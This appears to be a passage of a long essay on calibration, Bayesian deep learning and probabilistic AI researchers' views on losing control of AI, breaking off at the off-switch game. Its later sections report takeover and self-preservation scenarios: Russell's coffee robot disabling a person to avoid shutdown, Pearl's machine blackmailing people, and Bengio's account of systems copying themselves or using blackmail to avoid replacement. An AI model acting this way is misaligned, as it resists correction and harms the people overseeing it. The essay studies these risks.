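ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

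Suppose that a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 5 points |
| 30% | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, which includes both the model's overconfidence on one group and its underconfidence on the other. These errors almost cancel out in the overall averages, with a mean confidence of 69 percent and an accuracy of 70 percent.

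But a low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. Here, that would be 70 percent for every answer, which wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.16, and one that always gives 70 percent scores 0.21.

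The critics' best-known evidence comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), in which Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell found that an image classifier from the 1990s was fairly well calibrated but that its much more accurate successors were overconfident. They also found a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. If the scores for cat and dog are 4 and 0, the network gives "cat" a probability of 98 percent. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88 percent without changing the top answer.

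Temperature scaling complicated the Bayesian argument, because adjusting a single number after training did much of what a posterior was supposed to do. But that number has to be chosen using data similar to the data the network will later be used on. When researchers at Google tested several methods under distribution shift in 2019, calibration got worse as the shift grew, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up better than temperature scaling.

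OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives the model's ECE on a set of multiple-choice exam questions as 0.007 after its initial training on text, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 after further training to make it a helpful assistant. A plausible explanation is that training to predict the next word penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence, whereas the later training rewards answers that people like. Miani argues that larger models and data sets reduce miscalibration without removing the underlying defect, but GPT-4 had very little miscalibration before its later training, at least on familiar kinds of questions.

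### Current language models

Most recent tests ask a language model to state its confidence in words or numbers, because companies often don't release the underlying probabilities. Stated confidence can differ from those probabilities, and according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it can be more reliable than they are in models further trained on human feedback.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct. Their overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and most models were underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. It may not need a psychological explanation, because any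 person or model whose confidence responds only partly to difficulty will be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

To control the difficulty exactly, Michael and colleagues invented a task about lifespans. Given a person's sex and the age they have already reached, the model guesses the age at which they will die and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For guesses that had to be right to within a year, the models claimed 34.2 percent confidence on average, but the true figure was 9.6 percent. Models that reason before answering did much better over the whole task:

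| Type of model | Average confidence | True probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |
| Chat | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |

Both groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was almost entirely in judging how good their guesses were.

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always claiming 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, mostly because it gave high confidence to wrong answers about physical scenes and the wording of books.

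A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. One volunteer can't establish how well people do, but the result suggests that the best models were not unusually bad at judging their own answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate, because the model tied for first place to three decimals and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Flash-Lite is better evidence, because several older models easily beat it.

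Khaitan and colleagues chose much harder problems. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving, and to state its chance of success on each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. When a solved problem is compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher stated chance about 71 percent of the time, where random confidence would give 50 percent. The stated chances are therefore useful for deciding what to work on, but far from reliable. They are also more informative than the 71 percent suggests, because the model had already left out the problems it considered unpromising.

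Some of the remaining error seems to lie in how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that predicted well whether an answer was right, but the confidence the models stated followed an almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the first pattern greatly reduced the calibration error. These models therefore had a fairly good measure of their own uncertainty, contrary to the objection that networks have none, but their training had not connected it to what they told the user.

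### Keeping a posterior over the weights

Bayesian deep learning applies Ghahramani's method to a neural network. Instead of settling on one set of weights θ, it keeps a posterior over all of them and averages their predictions of the output y for a new input x:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ

A network with two weights shows the benefit. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). All such pairs also give the same prediction whenever x₁ equals x₂. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the three pairs above predict 1, 2 and 0. The disagreement shows that the training data don't determine the answer. Ordinary training would pick one pair of weights, so it wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

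Bayesian methods are difficult to scale to large networks. For a network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, a bell-curve posterior that records how each pair of weights varies together takes about 500 billion numbers. Treating the weights as independent takes only two million, but in the example above this would lose the one thing the data established, that w₁ and w₂ add up to 2. Miani concludes that Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers" on large models, because good approximations require too much computing power and less demanding ones have little advantage over ordinary training.

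Researchers have tried many compromises. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, can roughly approximate a posterior. One leaves dropout on after training, runs the network several times and looks at how much the answers vary. Miani's own method looks for changes to the weights that leave the outputs on the training data the same, such as raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount. It then varies the weights freely, but only in those directions. In Miani's experiments on large models, this gave better calibration than several established methods and used a manageable amount of memory.

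Priors are also hard to choose for neural networks. A doctor can say how common a disease is before seeing any records, but nobody has an opinion about the likely value of one weight among millions. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) makes this point and proposes adding Bayesian methods to existing networks instead of rebuilding deep learning around handcrafted priors. The difficulty of choosing priors also means that a Bayesian neural network addresses only one of the modellers' objections. It can represent uncertainty, but its assumptions are as hard to inspect as those of any other network.

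*Towards Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang and Yeung, 2016) proposed combining deep networks with graphical models so that part of the system would remain inspectable. The deep network would handle perception, such as reading text or images, and pass its results to the graphical model for higher-level inference. Language models now do much of that inference too.

In a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argued that researchers should persist with the approach because a posterior would help large models express uncertainty, learn from small amounts of data and adapt to new information. They admitted that computation remained a serious obstacle and suggested combining Bayesian methods with large pretrained models.

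One way to do so is low-rank adaptation, which adapts a language model to a new task by training a small number of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights has almost 17 million numbers, while a typical adaptation of it might have 65,536. A posterior over the extra weights is practical to compute, but it covers only uncertainty about the adaptation, so if the original model learned something false, the posterior won't reveal it. Bayesian methods are still uncommon, which Miani attributes to the trade-off between quality and compute.

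### How the modellers moved into deep learning

The proceedings of the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference show how much the field has changed. ML Anthology's *UAI 1996* lists 67 papers. About a quarter of the titles mention Bayesian or belief networks, and none mentions artificial neural networks. Darwiche co-wrote one of those papers, on computing with belief networks. The organisers did invite work on neural networks, but "Synthesis of Bayesian and neural net techniques" was only one of about thirty topics in AUAI's *Twelfth Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*.

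ML Anthology's *UAI 2025* lists 229 papers. Only one has a title that mentions Bayesian networks, and that paper is about using quantum computers to construct them faster. About 33 titles mention neural networks, deep learning, language models or related methods, and about 25 concern causality. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper on causal diagrams may use the mathematics of Bayesian networks without naming them, but the shift is too large to be explained by wording.

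The older subjects remain active. AUAI's *Subject Areas* (2025), the list of topics for the 2026 conference, includes graphical models and influence diagrams as well as foundation models and neural networks. According to AUAI's *Schedule*, causality, calibration and Bayesian inference each had their own session in 2026, and the best paper award went to work on causal effects. The deep learning session included a benchmark for Bayesian low-rank adaptation and a paper that used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to learn the structure of a Bayesian network.

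Individual researchers made the same move. Ghahramani, who had set deep learning's main successes aside in 2015, was chief scientist at Uber in 2018, when O'Reilly's notice for one of his talks listed Bayesian deep learning among his subjects. He later became a research leader at Google. Max Welling, a specialist in probabilistic models, invented the variational autoencoder with Diederik Kingma in 2013. It is a probabilistic model with hidden causes, in which neural networks compute the probabilities that an expert would once have supplied. Welling also co-wrote the 2024 position paper.

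Kevin Murphy, a researcher at Google who had earlier written widely used software for Bayesian networks, published *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* in 2012. In the preface to its 2022 successor, he noted that people usually date the start of the deep learning revolution to the same year. The new book has several chapters on neural networks, but Murphy kept probability as the framework for the whole subject, partly because he regards it as the best basis for decisions under uncertainty.

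The conference now also hosts work on AI safety. In 2025 it published a paper by Bengio and colleagues on whether a Bayesian oracle, a system that only estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own, could prevent an AI agent from doing harm. In 2026 UAI held its second workshop on safe AI, which focused on agents and how to audit and control them.

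## What these researchers have said about losing control of AI

Researchers in Bayesian networks and causal inference now run workshops on safe AI, but they disagree about how much to fear it. Pearl thinks machines could come to dominate humanity. Daphne Koller, who co-wrote a standard textbook on probabilistic graphical models, said in 2018 that it was too early to worry about that. These researchers' arguments matter more than their conclusions, because expertise in probability or causation does not let anyone foresee what future machines will do.

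### Pearl from 2018 to 2026

In his 2023 interview with Mackenzie, Pearl said, "I used to feel safe about AI." He had thought of intelligent machines as something like teenagers, who also think faster than their parents. Once in a while parents raise a Putin, he said, but most of the time education works. He had made the same comparison to the Spanish magazine XL Weekly in April 2022, adding that machines would be able to tell right from wrong as reliably as people do.

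By 2023 Pearl thought the comparison of intelligent machines to teenagers failed, because the machines would be "a hundred million times faster" than us and would know far more. Elsewhere in the interview he put the factor at one million or ten million, so he evidently just meant "much faster". The comparison is also weak because children are born with human needs and feelings and depend on their parents for years, and a machine might have neither trait. Pearl said he didn't know how to begin to speak about controlling such a machine, and added that Homo sapiens had wiped out the other human species.

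Pearl was already worried about AI before ChatGPT existed and before his reassuring interview of 2022. For *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Ford (2018) asked him what we should worry about. Pearl answered that "we are breeding a new species of intelligent animals". At first they would be domesticated, like chickens and dogs, but eventually they would act on their own. He wanted people to be cautious but did not know how they could be without suppressing science, so he stayed out of the debate on regulation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2019, he said that the new species could exceed our abilities, breed and take over the world, and that we don't understand what controlling it would mean.

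Pearl's hope that causal reasoning would make machines ethical does seem to have weakened. He had told Fridman that a machine with a model of itself, including its abilities and desires, could use that model to imagine what a person feels, which is roughly what compassion is. Counterfactuals would add regret, because the machine could compare what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently.

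Mackenzie reminded Pearl of this idea from their book, *The Book of Why*. Pearl still expected engineers to build regret and responsibility into machines, but he no longer thought these would be enough. He said that however well we program "the guards of responsibility", the new species might decide to dominate the world. It might try this as a small change to its plans, find it fun and continue.

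The argument from compassion to good behaviour has a gap, because a machine that can work out what hurts you can use the knowledge to spare you or to threaten you. Pearl had described the bad case in 2018, when he told Quanta Magazine that evil consists in putting one's own greed or grievance above the norms of society. He said a person has something like a software module that gives permission to satisfy hunger, and other modules, such as compassion, that enforce the norms. A robot would be capable of evil when it consistently ignored the modules that enforce the norms. That would be a useful warning sign in a program with labelled modules, but it is much harder to detect in a neural network, because nobody writes a compassion module for one.

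Pearl made his bleakest statements in January 2026, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, an episode of the podcast Making Sense (Harris, 2026). When Harris asked about machines that improve themselves until they escape our control, Pearl replied, "I don't see any computational impediments to that horrifying dream." He also said he did not think we could imagine an architecture that would assure us that AI was aligned with our survival.

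Both remarks are about what Pearl has not seen. He reasoned the same way about general AI when he told Ford he was convinced it was feasible because he knew of no theoretical obstacle. If nobody knows of an obstacle, we should take the possibility seriously, but we have learned nothing about how likely it is. Similarly, a safe architecture may exist even if nobody can imagine one today. Pearl has proved several impossibility results about causation, but he has not proved that a safe architecture is impossible.

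Pearl also refuses to give a probability. Harris told him that the people running the leading AI companies put the chance of an existential disaster at something like 20 percent and were still going as fast as possible. Harris contrasted them with the Manhattan Project physicists, who calculated that their bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Pearl answered that anyone who says 20 percent or 5 percent is "just talking", because we have no instrument for predicting whether we can control such machines.

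This is an odd position for the inventor of Bayesian networks, because many Bayesians would say that a probability expresses a degree of belief, which one can have about anything, including events that have never happened. Pearl is right that nobody has frequencies or a tested model from which to calculate the number. But people still have to decide whether to build the machines, and whoever goes ahead is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. Pearl says his own research contributes indirectly to general AI. He continues it because he is curious and wants to understand how people think.

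### The argument from curiosity

Pearl gave his fullest explanation of the danger on The Peterman Pod. He had just said that language models would need some understanding of causality to reach general intelligence, and he offered a baby as the model of how to acquire it. A baby in a crib is restless until it has worked out that the green toys make a noise and the yellow ones don't. Then it feels in control and can suck its pacifier. The interviewer suggested building a robot baby that plays with toys and feeds the results into a language model. "That is indeed the danger," said Pearl. His argument runs as follows:

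1. A generally intelligent machine has to find out for itself how the world works, so it needs curiosity.
2. Curiosity is a drive to control one's environment.
3. People are part of the machine's environment.
4. The machine will therefore try to control people.

In Pearl's scenario, the robot would notice that humans seem to act outside its control, and would find this intolerable. It might keep them as pets. It might also blackmail them, since it would know which thoughts they want to hide from their wives. Pearl doesn't think building a machine without curiosity would solve the problem, because he thinks such a machine would never reach general intelligence.

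Pearl argues that general intelligence needs curiosity. He says a monkey will work for a banana but, without that reward, has no interest in how bananas grow, and that this is why monkeys never discovered Maxwell's equations. But in 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps, and the monkeys learned to take them apart and kept doing so for days with no reward. If monkeys are curious too, something else must explain why only people do physics.

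An AI can also run experiments without wanting to. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested on broken greenhouses and data centres ran experiments because the task required it, so instructions can sometimes substitute for curiosity. Pearl could reply that instructions only cover questions somebody has thought of. The same tests give that reply some support, because the agents did far better when someone else had framed the question. They may have lacked curiosity, or they may just have needed better judgment about what to try next. Pearl calls the premise about curiosity a hypothesis, and is not sure that curiosity would be sufficient even if it is necessary.

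**Is curiosity a drive for control?** The argument depends most heavily on this premise, and it runs together two things that one can define separately. A machine may want to reduce its uncertainty. Or it may want its actions to make a difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave a measure of the latter in *Empowerment* (2005):

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the machine's action, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits the action conveys about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the machine might choose its actions.

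Suppose a robot has four buttons, each of which turns on a different light, but doesn't know which button goes with which light. A robot that seeks only information will press three buttons, infer what the fourth does, and stop. A robot that seeks empowerment has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of it as long as all the buttons work, and none if somebody shuts it in a cupboard where the buttons do nothing, so it will always have a reason to stay out of the cupboard.

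The baby in Pearl's example resembles the robot rewarded for gaining information, because it calms down once it understands the toys, while the robot that blackmails people resembles the one rewarded for gaining empowerment. Since programmers can reward either, general intelligence might need only the first kind of curiosity. In that case, Pearl's argument as he gave it on The Peterman Pod would fail.

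A machine that only wanted information could still be dangerous, because some of the most informative experiments on people are ones that no ethics committee would allow. The version Pearl gave on Making Sense is closer to this argument. He said that an intelligent system has to play with its environment to understand it, and that nothing would prevent it from playing with us. This version is better because it doesn't assume that the machine wants power over anybody.

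**Would the machine try to control people?** People are part of the machine's environment, but an agent can want control in general without trying to control every part of its environment, such as the weather. Pearl's examples show how easily people satisfy the need for control. He mentions societies that sacrificed children to end a drought, and says that people crave the feeling of control, which may be an illusion. A machine that needed only that feeling could have it without controlling anyone, although a very intelligent machine might not stay fooled.

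Human children are curious about other people too, and most of them learn to get along with others instead of ruling them. They have feelings for the people around them, and those people are also bigger than they are. Pearl's conclusion therefore also requires that the machine be much more capable than we are and that nothing else it cares about reliably protects us. He believes both. With these premises, the argument gives a good reason to worry about a curious machine, but much of that reason comes from the premises themselves, which would make almost any machine worrying.

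Pearl's views on this aren't all settled. A few minutes after the blackmail example, he wondered whether a robot might be a benevolent God, "both just and almighty". He said it was the first time he had thought about it, and that maybe it would be good.

### How Pearl can dismiss language models and fear general AI

Pearl has a low opinion of language models, but he fears general AI. He told Harris that language models had diverted the field from general AI, and that more data and computing power would not be enough to reach it. In his view, the danger starts with a machine that can discover causes for itself.

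Pearl therefore finds the weakness of language models comforting. He complained to Mackenzie that ChatGPT was slowing progress by drawing resources away from the right approach. When Mackenzie suggested that this might be a good thing, Pearl said he was torn: "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid". He still wanted some regulation to prevent dictators or greedy businesses from using ChatGPT to manipulate people. He said one could also form a committee to regulate general AI, but he didn't know what the committee would do.

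Pearl has urged the field since 2018 to give machines causal models, and he believes that doing so could produce general AI, "with the danger that it presents to us". These two opinions are consistent, but if he is right about both, following his advice would make the field more dangerous.

Pearl's comfort also depends on language models remaining unable to find causes for themselves. Some agents built on language models already did this in the 2026 experiments on simulated systems, though not reliably. Someone who accepts both Pearl's view of the danger and those results should be more worried about present systems than Pearl is.

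### Russell's coffee machine

Stuart Russell, Pearl's co-author on Bayesian networks, has warned about loss of control for longer and more systematically than Pearl has. In a 2014 newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, he wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues at length that humans could lose control of AI.

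Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to be curious or crave control. He stated it most compactly in an October 2019 Facebook exchange with Yann LeCun, who had just argued in *Scientific American* that machines would not want to dominate because they lack the instincts evolution gave animals. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

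If the reward for delivering the coffee is 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off on the way, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 for leaving the button alone and 1 for pressing it. The robot therefore presses the button, and would still do so if the chance were one in a million. Russell stressed that the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct or desire for power.

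LeCun replied that one would have to be very stupid to build a powerful machine without adding safeguards to its objective. A safeguard would work in this case, since any penalty above 0.01 for disabling the person makes the robot leave the button alone. Russell answers in *Human Compatible* that designers can't list in advance everything that people would object to. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and forgot to make an exception for his food. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether designers will find the dangerous omissions by trial and error while mistakes still do little harm, as LeCun expects, or will discover some of them only when the machine is too capable to correct.

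Russell's argument fits well with Pearl's ladder. The coffee robot has to know that being switched off would prevent it from delivering the coffee, and that pressing the button would keep it from being switched off. Both are facts about interventions, and a system that knew only which events tend to occur together would have no reason to press the button. The robot needs causal knowledge to form the dangerous plan, and a badly specified goal gives it a reason to carry the plan out.

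### Bengio's turn to safety

Yoshua Bengio came from deep learning and turned to causal inference late, through work on neural causal models and causal representations. He has said he did not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough until the months after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

That month he set out his reasons in an essay called *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argued that brains are biological machines, so machines with human-level intelligence are possible. A computer with human learning abilities would then surpass people, because computers have other advantages, such as sharing what they learn much faster than people can by talking. If it also acted autonomously, and its goals did not include the well-being of humanity, it could be catastrophic. This argument begins, like Pearl's, with the point that there is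 no theoretical obstacle. But Bengio thinks a harmful goal could come from a malicious user, or from training that fails to instil the goal its designers intended, and he doesn't tie the danger to curiosity. Unlike Pearl, he was willing to estimate the probability of catastrophe, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that he put it at about 20 percent.

More recently, Bengio said on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems already have goals "that we did not put in". He said that when they see in an experiment that a new version will replace them, they might hack other computers to copy themselves, or even resort to blackmail. Pearl's robot also used blackmail, but because it needed to feel in control, whereas these systems seem to be avoiding replacement, as Russell's coffee robot would. The researchers set up these situations to find out what the systems would do, so the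 tests show that the behaviour is possible but give little indication of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to try to build a safe kind of AI. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), in Fortune, reported that by January 2026 the work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", though he is hardly a neutral judge of his own project. When he discussed it in April on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the hosts' introduction included the critics' objection that his system may arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies are advancing so fast and their systems cost so much to match. Pearl and Bengio made nearly opposite statements in the same month. Pearl could not imagine an architecture that would assure our survival, while Bengio was confident that he was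 on the way to one.

### Horvitz and the 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz moved from doubt towards concern, the opposite of Bengio's recent shift. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. The participants included Michael Wellman, known for his work on qualitative versions of Bayesian networks, and Gregory Cooper, who had proved the NP-hardness result.

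Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, reported that the panel was generally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever better machines, and about large-scale loss of control. The members still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

In their 2015 article *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, another member of the panel, were sceptical of a runaway intelligence explosion because they thought it conflicted with what we know about computational complexity, which limits how efficiently any algorithm can learn and reason. They conceded that machines that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability. Their argument is a natural one for people who had spent years on NP-hard inference problems, but such limits usually concern exact answers in the worst case. People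 can't do exact inference in large networks either, so a machine could far surpass them without breaking any such limit.

They took one kind of failure more seriously and named it after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, the car might take the instruction literally and endanger pedestrians. This is a small-scale example of Russell's problem of the badly specified goal.

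Horvitz said in a video interview that year that he fundamentally did not think we would lose control of intelligent machines, because people would be proactive in how they used them. But he had just endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford and listed loss of control among its topics. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making mitigation of the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

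The signature is consistent with what he said in 2015. Somebody who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still want governments to work on preventing it, as they do with nuclear war. But signing was a stronger public position than the one the panel took. At least five other panel members signed: Selman, Wellman, David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith and Alan Mackworth.

### Koller's and Jordan's objections

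Koller, whom Ford interviewed for the same book, had the same technical background as Pearl but called the control problem "premature". She said that several breakthroughs still had to happen and that there were too many unknowns, including what would determine a superintelligent machine's goals and whether it would want to interact with us at all. The breakthroughs might come in a month or in 150 years, she said, but decades of engineering would follow, so general AI would not be something "that we just wake up to one day". Engineers could start thinking about safeguards once they knew what the key components were.

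Koller's argument relied on the state of the technology in 2018, much of which has changed. She pointed out that a network trained for one task was of little use for the next, that translation and computer vision needed different architectures, and that a few hundred examples were not usually enough for learning. Language models now handle thousands of different tasks, the transformer works for both text and images, and a handful of examples in a prompt is often enough. She also expected engineers to understand the components before the system became powerful, but that has not held up either, since no engineer chose the goals that Bengio describes.

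She also asked why machines would "even care about exterminating humans". Russell would answer that machines, like the coffee robot, needn't care about humans at all.

Her argument about policy is less dated. She thought governments understood AI too poorly to regulate it, and that less scrupulous countries would carry on regardless. If you stop, she argued, "someone else will" make the progress, and their intentions may be worse. She wanted society to let the technology advance and to channel it towards good uses with suitable safeguards. Whether that is wise depends on whether people can add the safeguards afterwards, which Russell and Pearl doubt. She also feared synthetic smallpox more than killer drones, because it could quickly kill many more people.

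Michael Jordan of Berkeley did as much as anyone to develop inference methods for large graphical models, and both Ghahramani and Bengio trained with him. He objects that people are worrying about the wrong thing. He opened his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* with a story about an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. The scan showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist said these raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. Amniocentesis would show whether the baby had it, but the procedure had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

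Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade earlier, on a machine with lower image resolution. He suspected that many of the white spots on the newer machine were noise. He and his wife declined the test, and their daughter was healthy, but he reckoned that other parents in the same position had agreed to it, and that some babies had died as a result.

The failure in this story was distribution shift in a medical system of scanners, databases and doctors, no part of which kept track of where the numbers had come from. Nobody lost control of an intelligent machine. Jordan argued that we lack an engineering discipline for building such systems safely, and that public excitement about machines that imitate people, which he thought were still far off, was diverting attention from the need for one.

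He continued this theme in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), where he objects to modeling AI on the intelligence of a single person, since much of human intelligence is social. He wants designers to combine computing with economics so that they consider social welfare from the start. In talks, he often uses the example of route advice. Telling one driver about a quiet street is helpful, but telling every driver causes a traffic jam. A more intelligent adviser won't help unless its design takes the other drivers into account.

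Jordan's claim is about priorities and doesn't show that people can't lose control of AI. In 2018 it was persuasive partly because of the premise that human-like AI was remote, which is much harder to defend now. But his examples add a possibility that Pearl and Russell, who both imagine a single machine acting against people, leave out. In the traffic jam, each driver gets reasonable advice and nobody is in charge of the result. If companies and governments handed most of their decisions to many interacting systems, people might lose control in the same way, even if no single machine tried to take it.

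### Schölkopf and the other causal schools

Bernhard Schölkopf, who led the programme for causal representation learning, has written far more about making AI robust than about machines escaping control. In his example of the lender, a system fails because customers learn to game its predictions, which is closer to Jordan's worries than to Pearl's. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The report treats loss of control as one of many risks, and one on which experts disagree. Advisers comment on drafts and need not agree with every conclusion, so his role shows little more than that he thinks the subject is worth studying.

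Donald Rubin and James Robins, who developed the potential outcomes framework, are not known for any public statements about AI escaping human control. Neither are Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who founded causal discovery. Their methods are used mainly in medicine and the social and natural sciences, where journalists seldom ask about superintelligence. Their silence does not show that they are unconcerned or that they agree with Pearl, who has argued with potential outcomes researchers about much less speculative matters.

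### What the signatures show

Several other researchers from these traditions signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. They include Hector Geffner, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Pearl; Victor Veitch, who works on causal inference and machine learning; Gregory Provan, who works on automated diagnosis; and Padhraic Smyth, who works on probabilistic models. Russell and Bengio also signed, as did Tom Everitt, Jonathan Richens and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, who use causal models to study AI safety.

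Some of these signatures are stronger evidence than others. Russell, Everitt, Richens and Kenton had already made safety a large part of their work, so their signatures are unsurprising. They also can't show that studying causation makes people worry about AI, since some of the four may have taken up causal models because they were already worried. Horvitz, Wellman, Geffner, Veitch, Provan and Smyth are better evidence because they had built their reputations on other subjects, but they are only six people in a large field. Nobody has reported how many of their colleagues read the statement and decided not to sign, and a missing name may only mean that the person wasn't asked.

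Signatories of the 2023 sentence may also disagree about how likely extinction is, when it might happen and what to do about it. Russell and Bengio signed two stronger appeals, both of which someone could reject while still agreeing with the sentence. In March 2023 they signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 they signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell said this was hardly a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

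The way an interview is conducted can bias the answers. Ford asked everyone in his book about the risks and let them revise the transcripts, so Pearl's and Koller's 2018 answers are probably their most considered. Pearl's later remarks are mostly spontaneous replies to people who were worried themselves. Fridman and Harris signed the 2023 statement, and Harris described the danger in detail before asking Pearl whether he agreed.

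The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), does not report separate results for specialists in Bayesian networks or causal inference. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, which did not include the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference. It is therefore unknown whether these specialists worry more or less than other AI researchers.

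## Uncertainty as a safeguard: assistance games and Bayesian oracles

Russell's coffee robot disables the person in its way because it is certain that fetching coffee is all that matters. If it were uncertain, it would have a reason to find out what the person wanted before acting. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Bengio proposes a machine that has no aims and only estimates probabilities, which people can use to block potentially harmful actions. Both proposals take their mathematics from probabilistic AI, and both depend on the machine's prior.

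### Assistance games

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists Russell's three principles for such a machine: its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Since the late 1990s, Russell and others had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two problems with having a robot simply adopt the preferences it infers. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee for itself. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because they never stop to show the robot where the spare beans are.

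Their solution was a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the person. Learning and teaching both increase the shared reward, so nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach.

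In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that learned from this only that paperclips were worth more than staples would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot can infer that they value both about equally and make 50 of each.

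Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its posterior over θ, which represents the human's preferences. The robot can therefore treat these preferences as a hidden variable, like the disease in a diagnostic network, and use existing algorithms for acting under uncertainty, although these are slow on large problems.

### The off-switch game

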